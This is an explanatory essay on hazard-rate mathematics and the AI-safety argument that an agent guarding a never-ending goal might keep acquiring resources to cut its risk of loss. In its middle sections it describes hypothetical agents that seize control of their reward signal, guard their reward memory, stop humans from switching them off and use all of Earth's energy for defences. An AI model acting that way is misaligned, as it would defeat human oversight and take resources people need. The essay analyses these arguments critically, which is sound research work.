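# Compounding hazard: why an agent guarding a lasting outcome might keep pushing its risk towards zero

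## What is a hazard rate, and why does a constant one make loss certain?

A hazard rate measures how likely something is to end in the next moment, given that it has lasted until now. Demographers use hazard rates to study deaths and marriages, and engineers use them to study how long machines run before they fail. The risk compounds over time, so even a small yearly risk can leave almost no chance of survival after enough years. If the rate stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

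In AI safety, this arithmetic supports an argument about goals that look modest. Suppose an AI system has the task of keeping one object intact. This is a bounded goal, meaning that fulfilling it directly takes only limited resources, such as a dry room, a good lock and perhaps a guard. Suppose also that the task has no end date. The intact object is then a lasting outcome, a state of affairs that an agent wants to persist and that never stops mattering. If any yearly risk of loss stays in place, the object will be destroyed sooner or later. Some writers infer that the system would keep spending resources to reduce the risk and would never have enough security. That inference takes several steps, some of which are open to dispute, but the underlying mathematics is sound if we are careful about its assumptions.

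### From a yearly risk to a chance of survival

A stone tablet sits in a vault beside a river, and only a flood of the size that hydrologists call a "1,000-year flood" can destroy it. The name misleads people, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, because such floods don't come at regular intervals. Each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of one, so the tablet's yearly risk is 0.1%. This *per-period risk*, written p, is the chance of loss within one period, given survival up to the start of that period.

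To last two years the tablet must survive the first and then the second, which has a chance of 0.999 × 0.999. Its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p)^n

The tablet has a 90.5% chance of surviving 100 years, so anyone who looks after it for a lifetime will very probably hand it on. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005%, or about one in 22,000. Its half-life, the time at which its chance of survival falls to 50%, is 693 years. Its mean life is longer, about 1,000 years, because a few such tablets would last for several thousand years and raise the average.

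The same calculation applies on a smaller scale to a homeowner's flood risk. USGS calculates that a house with a 1% yearly risk of flooding has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage.

### The same risk as a continuous rate

The year is an arbitrary interval for measuring risk, since a flood can come on any day. The *hazard rate*, h, measures the risk at each moment instead. It is the chance of loss within a short interval, given survival to the interval's start, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks towards zero. Like speed, it is a rate per unit of time and may vary from moment to moment.

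The step from the rate to the chance of survival is short, and Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, goes through it. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving to time t. Over a brief interval dt, the survivors lose a fraction h × dt of their number, so the logarithm of S falls at the rate h. Adding up those falls from the start, when S is 1, to a later time T gives

S(T) = e^(−H(T))

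where H(T), the *cumulative hazard*, is the hazard rate added up from the start to T. (The number e is about 2.718.) Rodríguez glosses the cumulative hazard as the sum of the risks faced along the way. It is not a probability, and it can grow past 1 without limit. A cumulative hazard of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival and a cumulative hazard of 10 leaves 0.005%, however long the hazard took to build up.

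When the hazard rate h is constant, the cumulative hazard over a time T is h × T, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−hT). The mean life is 1/h and the half-life is 0.693/h.

Converting between the yearly risk and the rate means making the two formulas agree over one year: 1 − p = e^(−h), so that

h = −ln(1 − p) and p = 1 − e^(−h)

For the tablet, a yearly risk of 0.001 converts to a hazard rate of 0.0010005 per year, a negligible difference. The difference matters for large risks, such as a 50% yearly risk, which converts to a rate of 0.69 per year. A NASA note, Adams (2017), *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, calculates the chance of a flood over ten years on land with a 1% yearly risk of flooding. Using 0.01 as a rate in the continuous formula gives 9.5%, while using it as a probability in the yearly formula gives 9.6%. The results differ slightly because a rate of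 0.01 and a yearly probability of 0.01 are different quantities. If the probability is first converted to a rate, the continuous formula also gives 9.6%.

Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, warn health economists that this conversion from rate to probability goes wrong when more than one thing can happen next, as when a healthy patient may either fall ill or die. The tablet can only be intact or destroyed, so the formula holds exactly. If fire could destroy it too, one would add the hazard rates for fire and flood and convert the total, because converting each rate separately and adding the probabilities would count some losses twice.

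### Why loss has probability one

To last forever, the tablet must survive every finite span of time, so its chance of lasting forever cannot exceed its chance of lasting T years, for any T. With a constant hazard rate h above zero, the chance of lasting T years is e^(−hT), which drops below any positive number once T is large enough. For the tablet, it drops below one in a million after about 13,800 years and below one in a trillion after about 27,600. The chance of lasting forever must therefore be zero, which means eventual loss has probability one.

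*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) and *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) both start from this result. Eubanks's paper covers what it would take to preserve anything indefinitely, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive.

So far the sums have assumed that each year's risk is the same and independent of earlier years. In reality, a flood that leaves the tablet intact may still crack the vault and make the next year more dangerous, or it may prompt the keepers to build a higher wall. The proof still holds, because the chance of lasting n years is always the chance of surviving the first year, times the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first, and so on. Eubanks writes the problem in this form. Suppose that each year's risk, given survival so far, is at least some fixed positive number δ, however small. Every factor in the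 product is then at most 1 − δ, so the whole product is at most (1 − δ)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The yearly risk may vary or depend on the past in any way, as long as it never falls below δ. Removing other dangers does not change this, because, as Eubanks notes, a single constant risk of total destruction is enough to bring the chance of lasting forever to zero.

Loss is certain even under a weaker condition than this one. *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy* (Steel, 2014), a note on the mathematics of dying and growing populations, proves the result assuming only that at every point, given survival so far, the chance of loss *at some time in the future* is at least a fixed positive number ε. Some years can therefore carry no risk at all. For example, a tablet that is safe except when a comet passes once in a thousand years, with a 1% chance of a hit each time,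 meets this condition.

The proof takes a few lines. Let L be the chance that loss ever comes, and let q be the chance that it has come by year n. Loss either comes by year n or comes later, so L equals q plus (1 − q) times the chance of later loss given survival to year n. That last chance is at least ε, so

L ≥ q + (1 − q)ε

As n grows, q rises towards L. In the limit, L ≥ L + (1 − L)ε, which holds only if L = 1.

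Steel suggests reading the lemma as a version of Murphy's Law, the saying that whatever can go wrong will. But the saying leaves out the condition that makes the lemma true. If the yearly risks shrink fast enough, there is a real chance of escaping loss forever, even though loss is possible every year.

### What "certain" means here

An event with probability one can still fail to happen. A fair coin could logically land heads on every toss forever, but the probability of that is zero. The tablet's eternal survival is impossible only in this sense.

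A constant hazard makes loss certain eventually, but not by any particular date. The tablet's mean life is 1,000 years, yet one that has already stood for 5,000 years will last another 1,000 on average, the same as a new one. Engineers call this constant-rate model "memoryless". Real floods are also irregularly timed. USGS reports that over 98 years of measurements on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years.

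And a sufficiently low hazard allows a very long life, as the figures for four constant yearly risks show.

| Yearly risk | Half-life | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 100 years | 0.004% | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | 1,000 years | 37% | practically nil | practically nil |
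| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | a million years | 99.9% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million years | a billion years | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

All four objects are certain to be lost eventually if their risks never change. But for someone who cares only about the next thousand years, the object in the last row is effectively permanent. The certainty of loss matters to a decision only when the decision-maker cares about periods comparable to 1/h or longer.

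### How demanding a long horizon is

People have poor intuitions about risk over long periods, and philosophers have argued over one example. Nick Bostrom imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion, which allows about 10^16 future lives. He concluded that cutting the risk of human extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this makes an enormous change sound tiny. The cut applies to *cumulative risk*, the chance that catastrophe strikes at least once in the whole billion years, but people can act only on the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. If the risk per century is a constant r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, and here N is ten million.

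Bostrom's cut implies a chance of at least one in a hundred million that humanity lasts the full billion years, which requires a per-century risk no higher than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which would give a chance about eleven times larger, but the slip does not affect his point.) Many of the writers Thorstad criticises put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times that limit. A constant 20% per century would give humanity a half-life of about 310 years.

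Even odds of lasting the billion years require a per-century risk of about 7 in a hundred million, and a 99% chance requires about one in a billion. Getting to even a tiny chance of lasting that long takes a huge reduction in risk, but going from there to even odds takes only a further 27-fold cut. The stone tablet's chance of lasting a billion years, written as a decimal, has more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

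Thorstad's critics mostly accept the arithmetic. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, agrees that lasting a billion years takes a risk of roughly one in a billion per year. But he thinks such levels occur in nature, citing the nautilus and its relatives, which have been around for 500 million years. This is weak evidence because the longest-lived of very many lineages will have been lucky as well as safe. Ord also makes a point that doesn't depend on the nautilus, which is that Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance that the risk will one day fall that low.

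A later reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes the same objection using a constant risk of 0.001% per thousand years, which leaves about a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years. This is almost exactly the tablet's chance of lasting 10,000 years, because the cumulative hazard is 10 in both cases. But the reply then rejects the assumption of constant risk, because advanced technology might bring the risk of extinction close to zero and keep it there.

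### The two premises

The proof that loss is certain rests on an unbounded horizon and on a hazard that does not fall towards zero.

If the horizon is finite, the chance of survival may be small but is never zero. An agent whose task ends in a hundred years can leave the tablet where it is and have a nine in ten chance of success. The horizon might also end for physical reasons. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that matter able to store information may be unstable, in which case no object or backup could outlast a certain age of the universe. An agent that discounts the future may also behave much as if its horizon were short.

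The assumption about the hazard is the easier one to doubt. Rodríguez calls the constant-hazard model central to the subject but probably too simple to be useful in applications by itself. He adds that an event is bound to occur only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and that many events are not bound to occur, since some people never marry and some never leave their jobs. Steel's lemma implies that anything with a real chance of lasting forever must grow safer as it ages, until the chance that it will ever perish falls towards zero. An agent guarding a stone tablet, which cannot protect itself, can try to make it safer in this way by moving the vault uphill and then looking for the next danger.

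## Why would an agent guarding something lasting keep paying to lower its hazard?

A keeper who moves the tablet's vault uphill lowers the hazard without removing it. Some danger remains, and given enough time it will destroy the tablet too, so the keeper has a reason to spend again. The argument that such an agent would never stop has four premises:

1. The agent values the persistence of some outcome, and there is no date after which the outcome stops mattering to it.
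2. Hazard compounds. A hazard rate that stays above some fixed positive level will end the outcome sooner or later, and a lower rate will on average end it later.
3. Whatever the hazard rate is now, more spending can lower it.
4. The agent has no better use for its resources.

The conclusion is that the agent will go on spending to lower its hazard rate, however low the rate already is.

Hazard compounds as a matter of arithmetic, but the other premises can fail. Some dangers may persist no matter how many resources the agent uses against them, and a real AI system may not care about any lasting outcome. Even if the premises hold, the conclusion follows only if a slightly lower hazard is worth something to the agent. How much it is worth depends on what "valuing persistence" means. The gain from one more small cut in the hazard rate is called the *marginal value of safety*. For one natural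 kind of goal, it rises as the object gets safer, and for another it is zero.

### Where the argument appears

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region of space, such as its home planet. He thinks it could still use the matter of other star systems to build ever stronger defences around that region. He accepts that each extra layer would add less protection than the one before, but thinks the building might continue indefinitely because better technology keeps making new material easier to get. For example, once a probe can copy itself, the superintelligence would need only one successful launch.

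Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, make the point about lasting goals more briefly in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect such an AI to have a great many goals, most of them perhaps easy to satisfy. But if it wanted to defend even one thing "until the end of time", they write, it would prefer that the universe's resources go into defences, in case distant aliens arrive in millions of years. Their simplest example is an AI that wants only to keep one particular car red. It could probably still use extra energy to build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

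The aliens matter to the agent only because its goal has no end date. An agent that had to keep the car red for a hundred years could ignore aliens who might arrive in a million years, however hostile they were.

Other writers reach the same conclusion from reinforcement learning, which trains software by giving it a numerical reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent trained this way may take control of its own reward. An article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and can't tell at first whether its reward follows the box or the camera. It tests this by holding a different number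 in front of the lens, and finds that the reward follows the camera. Its goal is then a lasting outcome, a camera that sees a 1 "forevermore". Asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk, so the agent would want to use all the energy on Earth to protect it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that has overwritten the few bits of memory where its reward is stored. It can then collect the maximum reward at every time step for as long as it keeps running, which gives it a reason to guard those bits and to stop humans from ever turning it off.

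These are thought experiments that rest on stated assumptions. Cohen and his co-authors discuss several ways to avoid this result. One is myopia, which means building agents that care only about the near future and so have no lasting outcome to guard.

### Doubt about a finished task is a different problem

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also give a second argument, easily confused with this one, that an agent may never be certain it has achieved its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent that wants ten paperclips and nothing else. When it seems to have finished, checking the count again is always worth more to it than stopping, because it may have miscounted. Bostrom adds that it may have false memories of making them. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise list the goal that an AI is "never certain it has accomplished"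 as a separate reason for it to keep using resources endlessly.

This kind of doubt doesn't compound. Say the agent is 99.9% sure that it has made its ten paperclips, and each recount cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. The first recount adds 0.09 percentage points of confidence, the next adds 0.009, and no number of recounts can add more than 0.1 in total. If the agent does nothing for a thousand years, its doubt will still be 0.1%. The tablet's hazard is 0.1% per year, which compounds to a 63% chance of loss over the same thousand years.

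In the red car example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the AI facing both problems. It spends energy to make extra sure that the car *is* red, because it is not fully certain of a present fact, and it builds defences so that the car will *stay* red. The distinction matters because the paperclip counter, which faces only the first problem, has almost nothing left to gain and will stop if it has anything else to do. But an agent guarding the car's colour for all time may still have a great deal to gain.

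### What one more cut in hazard is worth

Suppose each year of the tablet's existence counts equally, and the agent wants the tablet to last as long as possible on average. At a constant hazard rate h, the tablet lasts 1/h years on average, so each halving of h doubles its expected duration. That duration starts at 1,000 years. The first halving adds 1,000 years, the second adds 2,000 and the tenth adds 512,000.

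The marginal value of safety is the rate at which the tablet's expected life, 1/h, grows as the hazard h shrinks. That rate is 1/h², so the same cut adds more years when the hazard is already low. Cutting the hazard by one in a million per year adds about one year of expected life when the hazard is 1 in 1,000 per year, 101 years when it is 1 in 10,000, and 11,111 years when it is 1 in 100,000.

Each unit of hazard the agent removes is worth more than the last, whereas with most goods, such as loaves of bread, the tenth is worth less than the first. Bostrom expects extra defences to bring declining returns, and he may well be right about the engineering, because the hundredth metre of wall may remove far less hazard than the first did. Whether the agent keeps building therefore depends on how steeply the resources needed to remove each further unit of hazard increase. The result also relies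 on the agent valuing the billionth year as much as the first.

Things look different if the tablet must last until a date T years away and nothing after that matters. Its chance of success is e^(−hT), and perfect safety would raise that to 1, a gain of

1 − e^(−hT)

The gain from perfect safety is never more than hT, and is very close to it when hT is small. For a hundred-year task at the tablet's original hazard, perfect safety adds 9.5 percentage points. Once the keeper has reduced the hazard to one in a million per year, all further walls, locks and guards combined can add at most 0.01 of a percentage point.

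An agent with a task to finish can also reduce hT by finishing sooner, which shortens T. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another of their book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a plan lasting a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong than a plan lasting a hundred years. At the tablet's hazard rate, the hundred-year plan has a 9.5% risk and the one-week plan a risk of about 0.002%. An agent guarding a lasting outcome has no finish to bring forward, so it can reduce its risk only by lowering h.

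The strangest case is an agent that values an outcome only if it lasts forever. Any constant hazard above zero leaves no chance of that, so cutting the hazard from one in a hundred to one in a trillion gains the agent nothing by its own standard. It gets the full value if the hazard reaches zero.

Researchers who verify control systems have proved general results of this kind. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, gives a theorem for systems that move step by step under random disturbances. For a closed and bounded set of safe states, the chance of staying inside forever is zero from every starting point if and only if the set contains no *absorbing set*, a group of states in which suitable controls can hold the system with certainty. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a related equivalence in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems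 with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. In their setting, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if there is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. To certify a system, they look for such a set and then use sampled disturbances to bound the chance of reaching it safely within a finite time.

For the tablet, such a set might be a vault above the highest possible flood. The keeper's chance of preserving the tablet forever is then the chance of getting it there intact, and a lower wall helps only if it protects the tablet on the way.

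Both theorems assume that the set of safe states is bounded and that the probabilities of disturbances never change. They don't rule out a keeper who builds higher without end, so that the hazard keeps falling. If such a keeper could hold the cumulative hazard over all future years to 0.5, the tablet would have a 61% chance of lasting forever. Taking 0.1 off that total, in any year, would raise the chance to 67%. So even an agent that cares only whether the outcome lasts forever can value small cuts in hazard, if the total hazard is finite.

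The table compares the three goals at a few constant hazard rates, with a hundred-year task as the example of a deadline.

| Hazard rate per year | Expected duration, and gain from the next halving | Most that further safety can add to the chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 9.5 percentage points | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 1 point | 0 |
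| 1 in a million | a million years | 0.01 of a point | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | a billion years | 0.00001 of a point | 0 |

Writers don't always make clear which goal they have in mind. Taken literally, the agent in The Conversation's article wants to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever. If it could not remove some constant hazard, that probability would be zero whatever defences it built, so it would gain nothing from building them. The agent in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* collects reward at every time step, so it would gain from each improvement to its defences even if it knew that they would fail one day.

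### Protection for one century and protection for all of them

The case where every period counts equally has received the most careful treatment in a debate about human extinction. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, adapts a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he keeps it in the later journal version, *High risk, low reward*. His Simple Model gives every century of human existence the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it, added up without end:

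v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much. Both multiples are 1/h, as in the tablet example, minus one because Thorstad counts a century only if humanity survives to the end of it.

Thorstad shows that reducing the risk by a fraction f in the present century alone is worth f·v, whatever the level of risk. The action prevents a catastrophe with probability f·r, and that catastrophe would have destroyed this century and the expected future after it, which are together worth v/r. Multiplying f·r by v/r cancels r. Halving the risk for one century is therefore worth half a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth N centuries.

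A cut that applies to every future century is worth much more. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r for good, and the gain is

(f/(1 − f)) · (v/r)

At 20% risk per century, cutting the risk by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. Thorstad considers these figures modest. He argues that people who believe extinction risk is high have trouble defending the view that reducing it has astronomical value. In a comment under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, titotal applies the same formula to an invented AI that permanently halves a 20% risk. The value of the future rises from 4v to 9v, where v is the value of one century, and titotal calls this a good result but far from an astronomical one.

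But the formula puts no upper limit on the value of cutting risk. A 99% cut is worth 495 centuries, a 99.9% cut is worth 4,995, and a 100% cut has infinite value. Harris notes that removing all risk for good would then outrank anything else people could do, however small the original risk and however little value each century had, as long as it had some. Even a small chance of a 100% cut would have infinite value. Thorstad says he knows of no proposal that could remove the risk for all time. He also suggests it may be wise not to draw conclusions from infinite values while their place in decision theory is unsettled, partly because they encourage fanaticism, in which tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else.

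The argument therefore holds only if the agent can give the tablet lasting protection. A watchman who prevents every flood for one year adds one year to the tablet's expected life, whether the yearly hazard h is one in a hundred or one in a billion. A better site that permanently halves the hazard adds 1/h years. Hiring watchmen year after year can achieve as much as the better site, but only if the agent can count on paying them every year.

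Safety in the future also makes safety today more valuable. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting the present century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5% of a century if the risk is 20% per century, and half a century if the risk is 0.2%. He uses this against pessimists about extinction, because the high risks they estimate would leave little future to save. For an agent that can lower its own hazard, the same result means that each reduction strengthens the case for another.

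The effect is larger if later centuries are worth more, as they might be for a library that keeps growing. Thorstad finds that if value grows in proportion to time, cutting one century's risk by 10% is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much as the present century when it is 0.2%.

How far an agent could lower its hazard is an open question. Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, doubts that a risk of 10% per century could persist once a civilisation had mastered technology, since it could build defences against every known threat. He guesses there is perhaps a 20% chance that some threat has no defence, or no affordable one.

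### When there is nothing better to buy

An agent acts on a possible gain only if the gain beats whatever else it could do with the same resources. Standard decision theory has an agent choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a keeper's only goal is for the tablet to last a hundred years, and it has already brought the hazard down to one in a billion per year. Perfect safety would add about one ten-millionth to the chance of success. If the keeper has no other use for its steel and concrete, it gains nothing by saving them, so it builds another wall. It would do the same if the gain were a trillion times smaller, because it would still have no better use for the materials.

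The paperclip counter never stops counting for the same reason. If an agent has no other use for its resources, the size of the gain doesn't affect its choice, and neither does whether hazard compounds.

Suppose the hundred-year keeper also wants to print books, and values the tablet's survival to the end of the century as much as a million books. When the hazard is one in a million per year, removing it entirely is worth 100 books. At one in a billion, removing it is worth a tenth of a book. A wall that takes the same resources as printing one book is then not worth building, and the keeper goes back to printing.

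A keeper who values every year of the tablet's existence equally is harder to distract from lowering the hazard. Suppose it values each year as much as one book. At a yearly hazard of one in a million, the next halving adds a million expected years, so it is worth a million books. At one in a billion, it is worth a billion. Printing books therefore never becomes the better choice, unless halving the hazard takes more and more resources.

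A competing aim does limit this keeper's spending if both aims draw on the same income for as long as the tablet lasts. Imagine that the tablet matters only for its readers, so that a year's value is whatever share of income the keeper spends on readers that year. The rest, a share s, goes on protection, and suppose that doubling s halves the hazard. The expected duration is then proportional to s, and the total value is proportional to

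s(1 − s)

which is greatest when s is one half. The keeper spends half its income on protection for as long as the tablet lasts, and it accepts twice the hazard that it could have had by spending everything. If doubling s instead cut the hazard to a quarter, the best share would be two-thirds. This agent never stops paying for safety, but it doesn't push the hazard towards zero either. It settles at a constant level, at least while its income stays the same.

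A dislike of effort has a similar effect, because the agent stops when the next project would bring less than the effort takes away. A hundred-year keeper with even a faint dislike of work will eventually stop, because the remaining gain shrinks towards nothing. A keeper that wants only eternity won't start if it sees no way to make the hazard fall far enough. But a keeper that counts every year won't be stopped by a fixed amount of effort per halving, once the halvings have become worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, doubt that a very capable AI would stay lazy, partly because a lazy agent might find it easiest to build a harder-working one.

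*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, criticises the same weak point with a different argument. It examines the claim that agents with very different goals would all pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow objects that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but getting it would take time that Gallow values more than the money. The same can be true for an agent with a single goal. If it wants only to bring a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, it has no reason to hoard resources first, because hoarding would delay the milk.

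Some people answer that the costs would be trivial for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about its desires. This is a good reply to claims about all possible agents, but it has less force here because the agent's desire for a lasting outcome is a premise of the argument. If an agent wants only to preserve the tablet, any money it doesn't spend on a higher wall would go to a better roof or a second guard, which would also protect the tablet.

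Gallow also calculates what a superintelligence would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. The results include a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which fits an agent that works to remove risks, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Gallow stresses that a bias means only better than even odds. So the drive for ever more safety depends on having the kind of goal the first premise describes, and doesn't follow from intelligence with just any goal.

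Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that other aims would hold an AI back. They compare an easily satisfied aim to the need for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile canisters. The two conclude that if an AI has many such aims and one that nothing can satisfy, its preferences as a whole are insatiable, because it will put all its remaining resources towards that one. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compares easily satisfied preferences to hunger and sees nothing intrinsically dangerous in them.

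The reasoning about leftovers is sound for aims that eventually need no more resources. But the printing press and the readers can absorb resources without limit, so every unit used on the wall is one they could have used. That can stop an agent from putting more resources into safety, but it doesn't free any for anyone else, because a keeper who gives up building walls to print books without end will still want all the paper.

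## How fast must the hazard fall for anything to have a chance of lasting forever?

Suppose the tablet's vault stands in a more dangerous place, where the hazard rate starts at 0.2% per year but falls smoothly, halving every century. The rate never reaches zero, so a flood could destroy the tablet in any year. Even so, the tablet has about a 75% chance of lasting forever.

The survival formula, e^(−H(T)), explains why. A hazard rate is never negative, so the cumulative hazard H(T) can only grow or stay level as T increases. If it grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If it levels off at a finite total, H(∞), the chance of survival levels off too, and

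chance of lasting forever = e^(−H(∞))

which is above zero. Something therefore has a chance of lasting forever if and only if its cumulative hazard over all future time is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a set of conference slides on technology and human extinction, state the condition in this form.

In the example, the hazard rate after t years is 0.002 × 2^(−t/100). The first century adds 0.144 to the cumulative hazard, the second adds 0.072, the third adds 0.036, and so on. The total is

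H(∞) = 0.002 × 100 / ln 2 ≈ 0.29

and e^(−0.29) is about 0.75.

### Where the dividing line falls

A hazard can fall towards zero and still fall too slowly. Take a hazard rate of c/t, where t is the tablet's age in years and c is a constant. From year 1 to year T it adds up to

H(T) = c × ln T

The logarithm grows very slowly but has no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in age adds another 2.3c to the total, so eventual loss is certain. If the rate falls slightly faster, as c/t^(1+ε) for some ε above zero, the total from year 1 onwards is finite:

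H(∞) = c/ε

If the hazard is c/t, each halving of the hazard takes twice as long as the one before. The tablet then spends twice as long at half the danger, so every stage adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard, and the total grows without limit. If each halving takes only 1.9 times as long as the one before, each stage adds 95% as much as the last, and the total is finite.

(The line does not lie exactly at c/t. A hazard of c/(t × ln t) falls a little faster than c/t, and loss is still certain.)

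The table shows five vaults, each with a hazard that starts at 0.2% per year. In the formulas, u is 1 plus the vault's age in centuries.

| Hazard rate per year | Cumulative hazard over all time | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, constant | infinite | 14% | practically nil | 0 |
| 0.2% / u | infinite | 62% | 16% | 0 |
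| 0.2% / u^1.1 | 2 | 65% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.2% / u² | 0.2 | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.2%, halving every century | 0.29 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The second and third vaults have almost the same prospects for the first thousand years, yet only the third has any chance of lasting forever. If its exponent were 1.01 instead of 1.1, its total hazard would be 20 and its chance of lasting forever only about two in a billion. The fourth vault's hazard falls more slowly than the fifth's in the long run, but the fourth vault does better because its hazard falls faster in the first five centuries, when most of the danger comes.

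The tablet in the second vault is certain to be lost eventually, but its mean life is infinite because its chance of survival falls so slowly that the sum of that chance over all years has no limit. The vault therefore gives infinite expected value to a keeper who counts every year equally, but no chance of success to one who wants the tablet to last forever.

An early version of this dispute appears in the comments under *Beyond the Reach of God*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky arguing that no law of nature rules out the worst outcomes. One reader wrote that the probability of persisting forever is 0 unless it is exactly 1, because in infinite time all backup plans will eventually fail at the same time. Another replied that this seems to assume that the risks in different periods are independent, and that the chance of obliteration might instead fall exponentially over time, so that the chances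 add up to a finite total.

The reply is right, except about independence. The tablet's risks can be independent from year to year and still add up to 0.29. The first reader needed a risk that stays above some fixed level, or at least falls too slowly, and the possibility of loss in every period doesn't guarantee that. A risk of 1/(2n) in the nth period still makes loss certain, so a later commenter was wrong to suggest that any risk below 1/n is low enough.

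### Years at risk

Eubanks measures a falling hazard by comparing it with a constant one. Let a be the chance of surviving the first year. In his model the chance of surviving the second year, given survival of the first, is a^b, where b is a number between 0 and 1. For the third year it is a^(b²), and so on. Multiplying all of these together gives the chance of lasting forever:

a^(1 + b + b² + …) = a^(1/(1−b))

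Eubanks calls 1/(1 − b) the "years at risk". If b is 0.6, that is 2.5, so an infinite future carries as much risk as two and a half years at the first year's level. Something with a 90% chance of surviving its first year would then have a 77% chance of lasting forever.

For the tablet whose hazard halves every century, b is about 0.993, which gives 145 years at risk. Eubanks also considers yearly hazards that fall as 1/n^(1+ε), where n is the year. These give at least 1/ε years at risk, so a small enough positive ε makes the total as large as one likes, though still finite.

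The tablet has no chance of lasting forever if even one constant risk of total loss remains, such as Eubanks's example of a giant comet hitting the planet. Suppose a comet has a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying the tablet, and nobody can reduce it. The halving flood hazard still adds up to 0.29, but the comet adds 1 to the total every million years. The tablet's chance of lasting 10,000 years barely changes, at 74%. Its chance of lasting a million years drops from 75% to 28%, and its chance of lasting ten million years drops to 0.003%. A keeper who wants the tablet to last forever must therefore find every constant risk of total loss and make it shrink too.

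### Dangers met once and dangers met every year

Floods and comets are *state risks*, which accrue for as long as a situation lasts. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *transition risk* comes from passing from one situation to another, and the total danger generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The distinction seems to have originated in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risks "step risks".

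Moving the tablet uphill is a transition. If the porters have a 5% chance of dropping it, the move adds a one-time 0.051 to the cumulative hazard. If the new site lowers the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% per year, the reduction offsets that added risk after about 103 years. Moving the tablet therefore makes sense for a keeper with no end date, but not for one with a hundred-year task.

A single transition makes the cumulative hazard infinite only if it is certain to be fatal, but an endless series of transitions can do so even if each one is survivable. If every move had a 5% chance of breaking the tablet, the chance of survival would fall below one half after 14 moves.

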